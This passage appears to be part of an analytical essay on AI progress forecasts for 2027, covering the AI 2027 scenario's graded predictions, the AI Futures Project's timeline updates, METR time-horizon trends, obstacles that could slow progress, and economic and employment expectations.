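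*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is the main example of a forecast that was too fast. In it, AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027, which was their most likely year, although their median dates were somewhat later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, and raised the estimate to about 75% in July.

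That average hides large differences. A critic in Second Thoughts points out that, by the forecasters' own estimate, AI had sped up coding by only 17% of what they predicted, and argues that the overall score mostly reflects benchmarks and data-centre construction. A reply on the same page notes that AI companies' revenue has since overtaken the scenario. Todd's figures support this. The scenario put the largest AI company's annual revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

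### The AI Futures Project's dates

Lifland and Kokotajlo belong to the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario and now updates its forecasts about every quarter. The forecast dates have moved both later and earlier. The group's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model had. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for that milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

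The group originally used METR's time horizons to set its dates. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains two problems with this. Nobody knows what horizon would mean that coding is fully automated, and people disagree about whether growth will keep accelerating. That disagreement matters less for 2027 than for later years. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the 50% horizon would reach 21 weeks by the end of 2027 instead of 13, but it would become infinite in late 2029. The group now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, and also considers revenue.

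On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecasts much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. The term roughly means AI good enough that an AI company would rather rely only on automated researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

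Their main reason is METR's assessment of Anthropic, which they interpret as showing that AI has made overall progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. They then estimated the date of the superhuman researcher in several ways:

| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste (judging which research is worth doing) | July or September 2027 |
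| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend how much extra speed-up each benchmark point brings | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their full model that match the 1.7-fold effect | February 2027 (median) |

The agreement between these methods is weaker support than it seems, because they share much of the same evidence about AI companies' internal work. That evidence is also uncertain. If overall progress were only 1.3 times as fast as before, the low end of METR's range, and AI still accounted for about 80% of the increase, AI alone would make progress about 1.2 times as fast. That is within the 1.15 to 1.3 that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for 2026, so most of the case for moving the dates would disappear.

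Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. OpenAI announced in September that it had met its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. That is a lower standard than the AI Futures Project's and a later date, even though OpenAI has every reason to sound optimistic. A superhuman researcher in 2027 is possible, but the forecast moved this far because of one heavily redacted assessment, so it could easily move back.

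### Why progress could be slower

Scarce feedback is the most serious obstacle for agents doing office work, because reinforcement learning works poorly where success is hard to confirm. Newsroom America gives the example of choosing a new research direction. Similarly, a company may not know for months whether a letter persuaded a customer to stay.

Skills learned on checkable work carry over to other work to some extent. In the earlier test, for example, training on other professional work improved a model's results on office tasks. But progress could still be very uneven. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that, by the end of 2026, agents would have a horizon of years to decades at 50% reliability on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but only hours or days at 90% reliability.

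Training on long tasks also takes more running time. An agent that works four times as fast as a person needs 10 hours for a 40-hour task and 130 hours for a 520-hour one. In the same running time, the developer therefore gets one thirteenth as many finished attempts at the longer task to train on. Developers can reward intermediate steps instead, but then they have to judge those steps. If Cotra is right that long projects are mostly collections of shorter tasks, agents may not need much training on full-length projects.

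Limits on computing power could slow progress too. When reinforcement learning used a small share of the training budget, companies could expand it tenfold at little extra cost. Once it takes up a large share, another tenfold increase requires a much larger total budget. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in both training compute and the number of human researchers to slow.

METR's data showed no sign of such a slowdown by November. Mowshowitz also reports that METR found no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns at Anthropic that would stop progress from accelerating further, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. Automated researchers could find ways to use chips more efficiently, but they would still need chips for their experiments. The seven-month doubling is therefore a reasonable cautious case for 2027, but progress could be slower still.

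### Office work and the economy in 2027

In one of the few numerical forecasts for work in general, Todd predicts that people will use AI for 12% of work tasks by 2027, up from 5.7% at the end of 2025. Most forecasters had expected 4% by then. The measure counts assistance, so it could double without agents taking over any complete jobs.

State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) includes a more useful forecast for employers: an agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of customer work, without a new model. In the earlier invoice example, an agent that entered 97% of invoices correctly lost money. Halving its errors would raise its accuracy to 98.5%, just above the break-even rate of 98.2%. The report also predicts that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a rule on who is liable for agents' purchases. Such a rule would make it easier to let agents buy supplies,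 but it wouldn't make them better at choosing what to buy.

The economic forecasts are much more modest than the AI Futures Project's dates. The executives surveyed for *Firm Data on AI* expected only small changes in productivity and employment over three years. Both forecasts could be right about 2027, since AI able to do all office work could exist in December without having replaced many clerks. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or national output by late 2026, although most forecasters underestimated what AI could do. Another year of rapid growth in AI revenue with little change in national statistics therefore seems more likely than a sudden change in employment.

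### What to look for during 2027

| Forecast | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| METR's horizon doubles every 3.6 months | A 50% horizon of about 160 hours by the end of June |
| METR's horizon doubles every 7 months | About 80 hours by the end of June |
| OpenAI's success rates keep rising | 60% to 88% of four-to-eight-hour tasks completed without help by December |
| Todd's extension of Anthropic's data, quoted by Mowshowitz | Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 |
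| AI Futures Project | At least one AI company would rather give up its human researchers than its AI |
| State of AI Report | A documented case of an agent halving its failure rate on the job, and a card-company rule on agents' purchases |
| Todd | People use AI for about 12% of work tasks |
| Executives | Small changes in productivity and employment |

The AI Futures Project's milestone is the hardest to observe, because it concerns a choice that no company is likely to face. An AI company that stopped hiring researchers while its progress kept speeding up would be better evidence.

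METR may also struggle to distinguish the first two forecasts. The confidence interval for a single model could easily include both 80 and 160 hours, so telling them apart would take results from several models. Timing four people on one 13-week task would take about 2,080 hours, a full working year for one person. Kinniment and colleagues already say these abilities are getting harder to measure. By late 2027, success rates on work that companies have delegated may be more informative than another point on METR's chart, provided the companies also publish how they chose the tasks and how often somebody had to step in.
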